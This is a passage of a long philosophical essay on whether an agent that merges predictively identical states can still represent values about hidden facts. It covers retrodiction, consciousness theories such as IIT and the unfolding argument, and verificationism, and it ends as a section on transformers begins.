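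This probably explains some of the reluctance to enter Nozick's machine. In Weijers's experiments, the share choosing the machine rose by 16 percentage points when he rewrote the scenario to reduce distractions such as doubts about how well the machine works. It explains less of Rowland's result, because the story ruled out malfunctions and most participants said reality matters in itself. People can also come to value for its own sake something they first valued because it was useful. An agent that translates someone's utility function has to preserve what they value now, however they came to value it.

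### Keeping the past

When the missing difference lies in the past, the agent can keep more of its history than prediction requires. Rosas and colleagues describe two tools for this, intended for tracing how an AI system under test arrived at a bad outcome.

A retrodictive belief is the probability of each possible starting state, given everything the agent has done and observed since. Take the resettable bit from the previous section, with readings that are wrong 10% of the time, and suppose that it is equally likely to start at 0 or 1. The agent leaves it alone and reads 1, then resets it with a coin flip and reads 1 again. Rosas and colleagues keep track of the starting and current states together, in a matrix that the agent updates after every step:

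| | Bit is now 1 | Bit is now 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Bit started at 1 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Bit started at 0 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The column totals, 0.9 and 0.1, are the agent's belief about the current bit, which is all it needs for prediction. The row totals are its retrodictive belief, which gives a probability of 0.9 that the bit started at 1. If the first reading had been 0, the two rows would swap. The column totals would stay the same, so the epsilon-transducer merges the two histories, but the probability that the bit started at 1 would fall to 0.1. A utility function that depends on the starting bit therefore fails the factoring test on the transducer but passes it on the matrix.

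Keeping the extra information requires a matrix with an entry for every pair of states, and even that matrix covers only the first moment and the latest one. It also describes the hidden states of one particular model, so it is not canonical in the way that the transducer is. An agent with a different model would have a different matrix, and would need to translate what "started at 1" means.

The reverse-time causal states are canonical and concern the past, but they can differ from the ordinary causal states, as they do in the golden mean process. They also contain only what the future reveals about the past, so they wouldn't include your friend's choice of flowers.

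The second tool is a reversible transducer, a model that can also run backward. It takes the current state and the last action, draws an earlier state and the observation in between, and repeats. The model must produce the same interface in this direction as it does going forward. Theorem 4 of Rosas and colleagues states when this is possible for a model that runs up to time T:

p(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, a₀ … a_T) = p(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ) for every t up to T.

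Once you know the next state and the action that led to it, the agent's other actions give you no further information about the previous state.

A lamp with a single switch meets this condition. If the lamp is lit just after someone presses the switch, it was dark before. A lamp with separate "on" and "off" buttons doesn't meet it. If that lamp is lit just after someone presses "on", it may have been lit or dark before, depending on which button they pressed previously. A model that moves backward one action at a time doesn't have this information yet.

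Models without actions can always run backward, according to Rosas and colleagues. For the golden mean process, the reversed machine in state A emits a 1 and moves to A or B with equal probability, and in state B it emits a 0 and moves to A. This generates sequences with the correct probabilities, but it draws a possible past at random, which may not be the one that happened. Different histories that end in 1 lead to state A, so the state doesn't determine which of them to retrace.

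Looking backward therefore helps only if a record of the starting state survives in the agent or the world. If nothing the agent observes depends on the starting state, its retrodictive belief never changes. No observation depends on the hidden bit in the earlier example, so after a million steps the agent still assigns probability 0.8 to the bit having started at 1.

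## Conscious experience as a test case

The hidden bit is an invented example, but many people think that what they value most is hidden in much the same way. They want others to feel joy and not to suffer, but all they observe of those feelings is what people do and say. Anyone standing next to the tank in Nozick's experience machine could tell the simulated life from the real one, but philosophers disagree about whether any outside observer, even one who recorded every neuron, could tell a person with feelings from someone who did and said the same things while feeling nothing.

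### Zombies

The philosopher David Chalmers argued from the possibility of zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to conscious people but have no experiences. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, give the example of a zombie that touches a hot stove, shouts and pulls its hand away without feeling any pain. Applied to predictive states, the argument has three premises:

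1. Someone's utility function gives different values to a person in pain and a duplicate that feels nothing.
2. Such a duplicate is possible.
3. The person and the duplicate give every observation the same probability under every course of action.

The person and the duplicate therefore share a predictive state, and the utility function fails the factoring test. Which premise to reject depends on what experience is and how much the duplicate has in common with the person.

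- Epiphenomenalists think that brains cause experiences but that experiences cause nothing. They can accept all three premises, even for an exact physical duplicate.
- Functionalists think that what makes a state pain is its role, meaning what brings it about and what it leads to, including other mental states. They reject premise 2 for any duplicate that has a state with the same role.
- Illusionists think that experience, understood as something beyond what the brain does, is an illusion. They also reject premise 2, because there is nothing for the duplicate to lack. *No ghost in the machine* takes a similar view, and expects that the only thing left to explain will be why so many people believe there is a "hard problem" of consciousness.
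- Type physicalists think that pain is a particular kind of brain state, just as water is H₂O. They reject premise 2 for a physical duplicate but can accept it for one made of something else. For that duplicate they reject premise 3 if the observations include what it is made of.
- Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) think that experience depends on how the parts of a system affect one another. They reject premise 2 for a physical duplicate and accept it for a machine that behaves the same but has different wiring. Premise 3 then holds only if nobody examines the wiring.

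Nobody could knowingly build Chalmers's zombie, but engineers could in principle build a duplicate with different wiring.

### The unfolding argument

IIT starts from features that its supporters find in every experience, such as being a unified whole, and derives mathematical measures from them. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues explain in *Integrated information theory* (2026) that integrated information comes from the information a whole system's present state gives about its previous and next states, beyond what its parts give separately. A feed-forward network, in which signals travel in only one direction, has no integrated information, so according to IIT it has no experience as a whole. A recurrent network can have a lot of integrated information because its signals loop back.

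Doerig and colleagues point out that any recurrent network can be "unfolded" into a feed-forward one that matches its outputs for the same inputs, to any degree of accuracy. They combine this with three other premises. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements based on people's reports. They cannot distinguish two systems with the same inputs and outputs without looking inside them. Looking inside cannot show which one is conscious, because the link between brain activity and consciousness is what scientists are trying to discover. Doerig and colleagues conclude that IIT is either false or untestable.

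They imagine a surgeon replacing the part of someone's brain that processes sound with a feed-forward implant that sends the same signals to the rest of the brain. The person still says that they enjoy the sound of the rain. Either the person still hears it, which contradicts IIT, or they hear nothing and no report will ever reveal it. A report can also be wrong about the kind of experience. One could in principle build a system that reports seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it is smelling ham, by inserting a recurrent network into a feed-forward one and cancelling the recurrent network's effect on the output. A system built the same way could report joy while it suffers.

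The argument also applies to recurrent processing theory, which holds that visual experience begins when later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) classifies this theory as functionalist because it treats the pattern of causes as part of the function. Yet the theory implies that no purely feed-forward network is conscious, however it behaves. Calling a theory functionalist therefore doesn't settle whether behaviour is enough for experience.

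The states of a recurrent network and its unfolded feed-forward version do not always merge, because exact predictive states cover futures of every length and the two networks can eventually behave differently. For example, a recurrent network can track whether it has received an odd or even number of pulses since it was switched on, but a feed-forward network with a thousand layers forgets each pulse after a thousand steps. This makes little difference for people, since a large enough unfolded network could match a person's behavior for a lifetime.

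He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, describe a recurrent network of four noisy units and a feed-forward chain that have identical probabilities for the output two steps after each input. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits of integrated information, while the chain has none. Someone who only sets the input and reads the output at that delay gets no evidence about which network it is.

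### Two small machines

Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, found pairs of machines that always behave identically and have the same number of states. Their smallest example has two binary units.

In the first machine, both units read both values. At each step, the first unit becomes 1 if both values were 1 (an AND gate), and the second becomes 1 if at least one was (an OR gate). Each unit influences the other, and the machine has integrated information in every state. In the second machine, the first unit copies its own value, while the second is again an OR gate that reads both. The second unit doesn't influence the first, so the integrated information is zero.

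To see what an observer can learn, we can connect each machine to a screen that shows one of four letters, depending on the values of the two units. The screen doesn't affect the units.

| Letter now | Units in the AND/OR machine | Units in the COPY/OR machine | Next letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 00 | 00 | W |
| X | 01 | 11 | X |
| Y | 10 | 10 | X |
| Z | 11 | 01 | Z |

For example, when the AND/OR machine is in state 10, the AND gate gives 0 and the OR gate gives 1, so it moves to 01. From 10 the COPY/OR machine moves to 11. The screen shows X in both cases. (Hanson and Walker's text mixes up two of the labels, so the table follows the gates.)

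Suppose an agent doesn't know which machine is behind the screen. Its world model has eight hidden states, four for each machine. Once it has seen a letter, there are only three possible futures, which are W for ever, X for ever and Z for ever. The eight hidden states therefore fall into three predictive classes:

- W for ever contains 00 from each machine.
- X for ever contains 01 and 10 from the AND/OR machine, and 11 and 10 from the COPY/OR machine.
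- Z for ever contains 11 from the AND/OR machine and 01 from the COPY/OR machine.

A utility function that gives 1 to the machine with integrated information and 0 to the other fails the factoring test on all three classes. An agent that starts out thinking the two machines are equally likely will still think so after any number of letters.

Both machines in this pair have two units and four states, so integrated information does not measure efficiency. Comparing a network with its unfolded version leaves that possibility open, because the unfolded version usually needs many more units. Hanson and Walker conclude that any measure of consciousness should give the same value to isomorphic machines. They note that some computations with eight states need feedback if the machine has only three units. An observer who knew the size of such a machine could infer the feedback from its behaviour.

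### Reports and substitutions

*Falsification and consciousness* (Kleiner and Hoel, 2020) extends the unfolding argument to theories of consciousness in general. In its account, an experimenter uses a theory to predict a subject's experience from internal data, such as brain scans, and infers the actual experience from the subject's reports. The inferred experience counts against the theory if the theory does not allow it.

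A substitution replaces the subject with a system that gives the same reports, but the theory predicts an incompatible experience for that system. The experimenter infers the same experience in both cases, so at least one prediction must disagree with the inference. If one can always change the internal data without changing the reports, every possible report has a substitution. Kleiner and Hoel prove that in this case either the theory is already false or every inference from reports is wrong. A theory can avoid this result by making its predictions depend only on the reports, but then no experiment could falsify it.

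This dilemma has the same structure as the factoring test. Systems that behave alike under every course of action form one class. If a theory predicts the same experience for all members of each class, a utility function that depends only on the predicted experience passes the test, but Kleiner and Hoel consider such a theory unfalsifiable. If the theory predicts joy for one member of a class and nothing for another, a utility function that values joy fails the test, and the theory is open to substitution. So anyone who keeps only behavioural states must adopt a theory that no comparison with reports could refute in order to translate a concern for experience.

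Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, argues that no substitutions exist for a broad class of functionalist theories. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, disagrees. For any computable behaviour there is a shortest program that produces it, and this program depends only on the behaviour. If a theory's prediction for the original program differs from its prediction for the shortest one, the shortest program is a substitution; otherwise, the theory's prediction depends only on the original program's behaviour.

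Hoel then argues that present language models are not conscious, because they are so close to lookup tables with the same behaviour that no testable and informative theory could classify them as conscious. This argument also requires the assumption that a system can be conscious only if some testable theory could classify it as conscious. Hoel thinks theories based on continual learning avoid the dilemma.

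Defenders of IIT have accepted from the start that systems can behave alike and differ in experience. Under the heading "being is not doing", *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three machines that count coins in the same way but have different causal structures. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, objects that the unfolding argument excludes first-person experience as a way to validate reports. Healthy adults' reports are supported by their first-person knowledge that they are conscious, and an unfolded copy's reports would lack that support. Researchers should therefore test a theory on such people before applying it to machines.

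This seems a fair point about testing, since two identical reports need not be equally good evidence. But the tests so far have not settled much. Global neuronal workspace theory links experience to information that the brain broadcasts widely. Hoel counts the recent head-to-head comparison of this theory and IIT among the collaborations that failed, and notes that it led to accusations of pseudoscience. Barrett and colleagues add that nobody has calculated integrated information for any real physical system. The formulas assume that a system's next state depends only on its present state. Brains don't meet this condition at the scales scientists normally use to model them, so integrated information isn't well defined for a brain.

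### Looking inside

Screens and reports are a narrow choice of observations, and the target could also include the machine's internal states. In the two-unit example, seeing the units doesn't always reveal which machine is running. Both machines stay in 00, 01 or 11 if they start there, and they move to different states only from 10. An agent that finds the units at 00 can watch them forever without learning which machine it is watching. If it can also set the first unit to 1, it can tell after one step, because the AND/OR machine moves to 01 and the COPY/OR machine moves to 11.

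Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, make the same change to a theory of consciousness. They had previously defined a system's functional states by merging all states that give the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs, which is the epsilon-transducer rule without the probabilities. They now consider this definition incomplete because it gives a recurrent system, its unfolded copy and a lookup table the same states. Their new definition is based on how every relevant intervention, inside or outside the system, would change every relevant reading. If experience depends only on this richer structure, a simulation that really has the structure also has the experience.

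This target, like any richer one, gives a utility function a better chance of passing the factoring test, but someone has to decide which interventions and readings are relevant. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) acknowledges that a system does not choose its own boundary or interface, and that its states are independent of the observer only after a theory has fixed that boundary and interface. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) objects that two systems can share all of this causal organisation but be made of different materials. A type physicalist would also want the target to include the material.

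Once the target is fixed, looking inside can take few trials. He and colleagues calculate that, with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the recurrent network after about 17 trials. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials. Partial access can be much less useful. If one unit of a four-unit network goes unrecorded, networks can produce identical data even when their integrated information differs by as much as 1.13 bits, where the maximum for a network of that size is 1.21 bits.

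Doctors already use a test that combines an intervention with an internal measurement. They stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how varied its electrical response is. The response is reliably less varied in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakefulness, and the test has helped doctors assess patients with brain injuries. Barrett and colleagues describe the result as a proxy for integrated information, not an approximation to it, and say it arguably fits other theories equally well. This matters less for a utility function that mentions suffering than it does for IIT, because a measurement that distinguishes conscious patients from unconscious ones is worth including in the target whichever theory explains it.

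### The first-person reply

Another, more direct objection to premise 3 is that experience makes an obvious difference to its subject, even if it makes none to what outsiders observe. If the target includes each subject's own evidence, just as it could include what the colonists on the unreachable ship see, then pain and its absence correspond to different states.

The suggestion works well in some cases. Suppose two drugs each keep a patient motionless during surgery and leave no memory of it, but under one of them the patient feels everything. The surgeon sees no difference, and both patients later say they felt nothing. During the operation, however, the patients have different evidence and presumably different brain activity. Asking what the subject could tell at the time leads to the right repair, which is to record the brain.

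The reply is less clearly useful when the duplicate matches the subject's memory, reports and reasoning at every moment. "The subject's own evidence" might mean the sensory signals, memories and judgements that affect what the subject does next. A zombie has all of these, so adding them to the target doesn't distinguish it from the person. Like the person, the zombie remembers touching the stove, judges that the stove hurt and avoids it in future.

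The phrase might instead mean the experience itself. The states then differ and the utility function passes, but only because the agent has put what it values into the target. This is circular in the same way as including the utility function itself.

The reply is still partly right, because if you are in pain, you can rule out being a zombie now, regardless of what an outsider can tell. But you can't rule it out for anyone else this way, and perhaps not even for yourself in the future. Suppose you volunteer for the feed-forward hearing implant to find out whether it preserves experience. The rest of your brain receives the same signals as before, so afterwards you will remember hearing the rain and say that the implant works, whether or not you heard anything.

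Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) use this kind of case against IIT in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*. They argue that IIT makes experience epiphenomenal, so nobody can trust reports of it, even though IIT bases its starting points on such reports. In a discussion of the related paper *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, one reader argues that introspection responds only to causal and functional details that a brain shares with its simulation. If so, introspection gives the brain no better reason to believe in its own experience than it gives the simulation.

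Chalmers's fading qualia argument tries to use this to support functionalism. If someone's neurons were replaced one at a time with chips that do the same job, and their experience slowly faded, they would be badly wrong about their own mind while reasoning normally in every other way, which seems hard to believe. Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, calls this perhaps the strongest argument that a conscious system need not be made of any particular material, but thinks one can resist it by assuming, among other things, that consciousness has vague boundaries. So the argument gives some support to functionalism without ruling out type physicalism.

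### Before translating suffering or joy

To translate a utility function that mentions suffering, an agent must know what is inside each system and which internal features accompany suffering. More measurements can answer the first question without helping with the second.

Suppose a clinic can install either a recurrent hearing implant or a feed-forward one. Both produce the same behaviour, the recurrent one costs 1 more, and the experience of hearing is worth 10. The agent is sure that the recurrent implant preserves the experience and thinks there is a 70% chance that the feed-forward one does. The expected value is then 10 − 1 = 9 for the recurrent implant and 0.7 × 10 = 7 for the feed-forward one. If the agent's states record only behaviour, it can distinguish the implants only by cost, so it chooses the feed-forward one despite its lower expected value.

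Adding the wiring to the target lets the agent represent the difference, and a few trials will show which implant a patient has. The 70% stays where it was. At anything above 90% the agent should choose the feed-forward implant, so the decision depends on a probability that has to come from a theory of consciousness. What the target has to contain, and the harm from a mistake, vary with the theory:

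| If this view is true | The target has to include | A mistake that an agent could make |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | The internal states that play the relevant roles | It treats a lookup table as a happy person, or ignores suffering in anything without neurons. |
| Illusionism | The processes that people's concern about pain turns out to be about | It looks for an extra property, finds none and concludes that nobody suffers. |
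| Type physicalism | The material as well as the organisation | It replaces people with copies that feel nothing. |
| IIT | How each part affects the others | It accepts a feed-forward copy of a happy person as just as good. |
| Epiphenomenalism | Experience itself, which no observation reveals | It relies on a false rule about which brains feel pain, and never finds out. |

Under epiphenomenalism, the agent can still write a rule into its model, such as that any system organised like a brain in pain is in pain. The model then contains no zombies, and if its states are fine enough to show the organisation, the utility function can pass the factoring test. But a rival rule that applies only to living tissue predicts the same observations, so the agent would be relying on its prior beliefs to choose between them, as it did with the hidden bit.

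When in doubt, it seems better to put too much in the target than too little. An agent that keeps the wiring can still give both kinds the same value if it later concludes that only behaviour matters, but once it discards the wiring, it can't recover it from the predictive states. Keeping the extra detail takes more memory, and the agent could still give the wrong value to a system that suffers.

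An agent that accepted IIT would still have to find suffering in the theory's mathematics, and the amount of integrated information is a poor substitute for it. Barrett and colleagues discuss a grid of inactive logic gates whose integrated information grows without limit as the grid gets larger. On their reading of IIT, the grid would experience an empty, unchanging space. An agent that translated "joy" as a large amount of integrated information might fill the world with such grids.

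The amount can also jump. He and colleagues describe a network whose integrated information falls from 1.13 bits to 0.33 bits after an arbitrarily small change in the reliability of one unit. Kosoy's rewards have to be continuous for an experiment to estimate them, and this quantity is not continuous. The network's full cause-effect structure, which IIT identifies with the experience, changes by only 0.02% for a change of one part in ten thousand. The structure is therefore a better place to look for suffering, but Barrett and colleagues find it hard to see how IIT could capture a capacity for suffering at all.

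## Whether discarding idle distinctions amounts to verificationism about values

An agent that merges states with the same predictions has only simplified its model. Someone who adds that nothing of value can have been lost goes further, towards verificationism, the view that a statement has meaning only if some observation could count for or against it. Three different theses could lie behind the addition:

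- The semantic thesis is that a value cannot refer to a predictively idle difference. Someone who says they want the hidden bit to be 1 has not managed to want anything.
- The practical thesis is that an agent cannot learn to serve such a value, because no experience would tell it whether it was succeeding.
- The normative thesis is that an agent ought not to hold such a value.

The semantic thesis would make the practical one trivially true, because there would be no value to serve. The practical thesis does not imply the semantic one, because a widow can want her husband to have died without pain, and know exactly what she wants, even if she will never find out whether he did. The practical thesis implies the normative one only if we add the premise that agents should hold only values they can learn to serve.

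### Kosoy's monster

In Kosoy's unlearnable example, one action leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, and nothing the agent sees reveals which is which. Kosoy compares this to a donor who cares about a Flying Spaghetti Monster (the mock deity of a parody religion) instead of people in Africa. Someone can measure how people in Africa are doing, but the world behaves the same regardless of whether the monster exists or how it is doing. This is why she attaches rewards to instrumental states rather than to labels in a model.

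The example supports the practical thesis. With γ = 0.9, the agent's regret is 4.5, and no observation can help the agent reduce it. But the same figure counts against the semantic thesis, because the agent can lose 4.5 only if the two states differ in value. Kosoy also accepts unobservable rewards for agents that give up any guarantee of learning, which would make no sense if such rewards were meaningless.

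It would be silly to care about the monster, but mostly because it is silly to believe in it. Someone with good reason to believe in a creature that suffers unseen would not be silly to care about it. The comparison therefore supports the normative thesis less than it may seem to.

A better argument for the normative thesis is that values about unobservable things leave an agent open to fraud it can't detect. Suppose a priest persuades the donor that the monster suffers unless she pays him ten dollars a week. Nothing she could ever observe would expose him, whereas an audit could expose a fraudulent malaria charity. This vulnerability is a good reason not to build an agent with such values or let it acquire new ones, but a much weaker reason to ignore values that someone already has.

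Kosoy's affine rewards also give the same value to any two mixtures of states that no experiment can tell apart. She treats a mixture as a lottery and relies on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that an agent with consistent preferences values a lottery at the average value of its prizes.

The digit machine, which answers one question about its pair of digits and then replaces the pair, shows what this argument assumes. Suppose a factory makes one model that starts at 11 or 00 with equal probability, and another that starts at 10 or 01. A buyer who wants the pair 11 values them at 1/2 and 0. Both values are averages over prizes, as the theorem requires. The buyer is mistaken only if the prize is the machine's behaviour rather than the pair of digits inside it, which is the point in dispute. No question the buyer asks can distinguish the two models, but the worker who loaded the digits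 knows which is which. So the argument shows that the buyer can't detect the difference by experiment, but leaves open whether the buyer may care about it.

Rosas and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion from the uniqueness of the epsilon-transducer: agents with the same interface may have different metaphysics but must agree about what they can verify. One agent might believe in the monster and another might not, yet both would arrive at the same transducer. A translator can infer from this which parts of the two models are sure to match. But the result does not support the semantic thesis, because if the other parts meant nothing, the agents would not have different metaphysics.

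### The verification principle

The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers active in the 1920s and 1930s, defended the semantic thesis for statements. In *Positivism and Realism*, Schlick (1932) argued that a proposition has meaning only if it makes a verifiable difference whether it is true or false. In an example much like Kosoy's monster, he imagined someone who claims that every electron contains a nucleus that never has any outside effects. This person has to admit that nothing would be different without the nucleus, so Schlick concluded that they have not said anything.

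Ayer proposes a similar test in "The Elimination of Metaphysics", the first chapter of *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). On this test, a sentence is factually significant to someone only if they know which observations would lead them to accept or reject it. If it is consistent with every assumption about their future experience, it is a tautology or a pseudo-proposition.

This sounds like the rule by which an epsilon-transducer merges histories, but Ayer and Schlick count far more observations, because they require only verification in principle. Their standard example was a mountain on the far side of the moon, which nobody had seen but anyone could see from the right place. Schlick's *Unanswerable Questions* (1935) adds the questions of what Plato did at eight o'clock on the morning of his fiftieth birthday and how much Homer weighed when he wrote the first line of the *Iliad*. Only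 accidents, such as the loss of any notes that Plato's friends took, keep us from answering these questions. Even a law of nature counts as an accident if we can say how it would have to change for us to get an answer.

| Difference | Does it change anything the agent could observe? | Would Schlick count it as meaningful? |
|---|---|---|
| Heart or diamond on top, for a robot that sees only colours | No | Yes |
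| Whether colonists beyond the cosmic horizon are starving | No | Yes |
| Homer's weight | No | Yes |
| A hidden bit about which the model specifies only two labels | No | No |
| The monster's mood | No | No |

Discarding idle distinctions therefore removes much more than the verification principle does. It also requires no claim about meaning, since an agent may merge two histories just to save memory. It becomes verificationism only when someone denies that the merged histories could differ in value. Schlick's standard does not support that denial in the first three cases.

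Three astronauts travelled round the moon in 1968, though Schlick had been sure that nobody ever would. If an agent had dropped the moon's far side from its values in 1935 because it was out of reach, the agent would have had no preferences about it by the time people could change anything there.

### The objections, applied to utility functions

According to *Logical empiricism as scientific philosophy*, standard histories of philosophy now treat the verificationist theory of meaning as naive and mistaken. Not all of the objections that led to this verdict apply to values.

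One objection is that the verification principle fails its own test, since it is neither a tautology nor something observation could confirm. Hempel (1950), in *Problems and changes in the empiricist criterion of meaning*, replies that the principle is a proposal about how to use the word "meaningful". A proposal is neither true nor false, but it should fit the clear cases and help build a systematic theory of knowledge. Melogno, in *Verificationism and Self-Refutation*, agrees that logical empiricists had consistent answers and thinks the objection confuses levels of language.

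Someone who proposes a rule against valuing idle differences as a design rule can use the same defence, but the rule must then fit the clear cases. Hempel would reject any criterion that made descriptions of past events meaningless. Similarly, a rule that forbids wanting one's friends to be real, or wanting a promise to the dead to be kept, fits badly with what people value. The normative thesis isn't self-refuting, but it is inadequate as an account of human values.

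Hempel's own difficulty was that every precise version of the principle excluded too much or too little.

- If a meaningful sentence must be conclusively verifiable, universal laws are meaningless, because no finite number of observations can prove them.
- If it must be conclusively refutable, "there is at least one unicorn" is meaningless. Yet "All swans are white and the absolute is perfect" passes, because a black swan would refute the whole sentence.
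- Ayer asked only that a sentence, together with other premises, imply some observation that those premises don't imply alone. But "the absolute is perfect" passes this test with the help of the premise "if the absolute is perfect, this apple is red".

The swan sentence has a counterpart among utility functions. Suppose a donor values a saved life at 10 and a happy monster at 3, and adds the two. Her total depends partly on something observable, so a test of the whole function might accept the monster term. The factoring test rejects it because it compares values state by state, and a saved life is worth 13 with a happy monster but 10 with an unhappy one, even though the two states are in the same class. Hempel noted that his difficulty would not arise in an artificial language with a suitably chosen vocabulary and grammar, and a world model is roughly such a language.

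Kosoy's rewards, however, still face the problem with universal laws. Suppose an agent values a night-light at 1 if it never goes out and at 0 otherwise. This utility function passes the factoring test, because a predictive state determines the probability of every possible future. But a light that fails after a million nights is worth 0 and one that never fails is worth 1, although the two behave alike for a million nights. The reward is therefore not continuous, and by Kosoy's theorem no experiment that is certain to stop can estimate it. The reward becomes continuous if the agent instead values each night of light separately and gives later nights less and less weight. Ayer made a comparable concession for laws when he required only that experience make them probable.

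Holism is a stronger objection to the semantic thesis. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) argued that we test statements against experience together, not one at a time, since a scientist can keep almost any statement despite contrary evidence by changing others. He concluded that the smallest unit with empirical significance is the whole of science. Hempel later came to the similar view that significance belongs to systems of sentences, and he thought philosophers should replace the concept of significance with matters of degree such as simplicity and predictive power.

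If Quine is right, hardly any latent implies an observation by itself, so a latent's failure to do so doesn't show that it is idle. For example, the two middle cells of de Blanc's corridor look identical and differ only because of the rules for moving between cells. The factoring test avoids this objection because it uses the whole model to derive each state's predictions. But this makes idleness relative to a particular model. If a later physical theory connects the hidden bit to a detector, the bit will no longer be idle, and an agent that kept only the values of its old predictive states won't be able to determine which reading it prefers. The agent should therefore also keep its original utility function.

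The remaining objection concerns unreachable places and times. Hempel was willing to count "the largest dinosaur in a New York museum had a blue tongue" as an observation sentence. Nobody can check it, but a blue tongue is something one can see, for instance on a chow dog. The same standard admits statements about the colonists beyond the horizon. Schlick also accepted talk of life after death, since one could find out by dying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vienna Circle*, his final criterion had clearly gone beyond empiricist limits. A strict thesis about meaning would therefore make the dinosaur sentence meaningless, while one lenient enough to admit these cases would exclude hardly anything that people value.

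### Reference through theory

Quine treats physical objects as posits rather than defining them in terms of experience. We assume them because they make experience easier to predict, much as someone interested only in rational numbers might add irrational numbers to simplify the algebra. Hempel similarly says that scientific statements have "surplus meaning" beyond anything observation sentences can express. Neither was writing about values, but if words refer in this way, a utility function can mention anything in the agent's best theory, including people nobody will ever hear from.

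This seems a better account of ordinary values than verificationism. Its weakness is that people can refer to a thing only if a theory gives it some role. The hidden bit has almost no role, whereas colonists have a rich one, because they eat, farm and fall ill, and biology distinguishes thriving colonists from starving ones in many ways.

An observer can still tell that an agent cares about the bit. Hempel (1976), in *Empiricist criteria of cognitive significance*, mentions the pragmatist maxim that "a difference must make a difference to be a difference". The agent's concern for the bit meets this standard, because it makes the agent refuse a payment of 1 that an indifferent agent would accept. But an observer can't tell from the agent's choices which value of the bit it wants. An agent that wants h to be 1, and gives h = 1 probability 0.8, values not flipping the bit at 8 and flipping it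 at 2. An agent that wants h to be 0, and gives h = 1 probability 0.2, values the two options the same way. The rest of the theory can't determine which value the agent wants either, because swapping the labels 0 and 1 leaves every law unchanged. The semantic thesis is plausible for a difference like this one, which consists of little more than two labels.

Otto Neurath, another member of the Vienna Circle, had a test that suits values better than verifiability does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he described metaphysical statements as "isolated", meaning that they neither follow from the statements we accept on evidence or logic nor have consequences for them. Statements about the monster are isolated in this sense, whereas statements about the colony's harvests follow from laws that farmers test on Earth every year. According to the encyclopedia, this kind of test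 may amount to biased dismissal without a precise way to tell when a statement makes an appreciable difference. That is a real worry for borderline cases, such as whether a machine with unfamiliar wiring feels pain.

Reference through theory also makes values depend on the theory. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues against the view that a utility function takes as its inputs whole physical worlds made of some basic stuff, such as quarks or vibrating strings. On that view, every change in fundamental physics causes an ontological crisis. Knowing what the old values referred to helps, but the agent still needs a map to the new theory.

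### What simplicity can supply

The practical thesis is too strong as it stands, because an agent can have evidence about things it will never observe. A theory in which the colonists vanish beyond the horizon needs an extra law, as in the case of the photon that passes out of reach. Suppose stating this law takes 20 bits. A common way to formalise Occam's razor halves a theory's prior probability for each extra bit, which makes the vanishing theory about a million times less probable than the theory without the law. No observation favours either theory, so this ratio never changes.

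If loading enough seed for the colony lowers utility by 1 and a thriving colony adds 100, the agent should load the seed. An agent that knew the truth would do better only if the colonists were going to vanish, because it would then leave the seed behind and avoid that loss. The regret is therefore about one millionth. Like the 4.5 in Kosoy's example, it never shrinks with experience, but it is too small to matter.

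Simplicity favors neither value of the hidden bit h. A model in which h starts at 1 is as short as one in which it starts at 0, and for every law under which an action sets h to 1, there is an equally short law under which that action sets h to 0. An agent relying only on simplicity would therefore consider both values equally likely. Flipping and not flipping would each be worth 5, so merging the two values would not change which action it chose. The merger made the earlier agent worse off only because that agent had a prior of 0.8 that neither evidence nor simplicity supported.

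Our confidence that a brick house in an empty street still exists depends on simplicity, because a theory in which the house vanishes whenever nobody could detect its absence predicts exactly what everyone will see. One might object that simplicity makes a theory convenient, not true, and Quine does call the considerations that guide such choices pragmatic. But anyone who refuses to let simplicity count in the case of the colonists must also give up confidence in the house.

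### How much a translator needs

Even with sensible probabilities, the agent has to work out what in its new theory corresponds to the colonists, and the lack of observations is a bigger problem for this step. If it mistranslates "thriving" for people on Earth, they will fall ill or complain, and it can correct the mistake. It can't correct a mistake about the colonists this way, because it will never receive any observations from the colony.

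The agent can reduce the risk by testing its translation on Earth and then applying the same rule to the colony. This catches any error that shows up in both places, but not a rule that works only on Earth. Suppose the agent translates "well fed" as "eats at least 2,000 calories a day", which fits nearly everyone it can check. If the colonists' descendants are much smaller, the rule will count well-fed people as starving, and the agent may send food instead of the medicine they need. The agent can't test a rule for the monster on anything, on Earth or elsewhere.

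So the practical thesis holds for isolated differences, and in a weaker form for the rest. An agent can learn much about how to serve the colonists, but where it cannot check, it has to rely on simplicity and on a translation it can test only in other cases. The semantic thesis holds at most for bare labels. The normative thesis amounts to sound advice against giving an agent values that anyone could exploit without fear of discovery.

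A translator therefore needs more than the predictive states. For each idle difference someone values, it needs the latent, the laws connecting the latent to things it can observe, and the prior probabilities the person relied on where the evidence didn't settle the question. If no law connects the latent to anything else, the translator can still copy it into the new model with its old probabilities, but no evidence will ever show whether it swapped the labels.

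## Checking whether trained networks contain these states

The theorems about causal states describe perfect predictors. A trained neural network at best closely approximates one, and it usually learns a narrower task than predicting the whole future. Most language models learn by next-token prediction, in which training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next in a text. To find a valued distinction in such a network, we first need to know which distinctions this training keeps.

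### Belief states inside transformers

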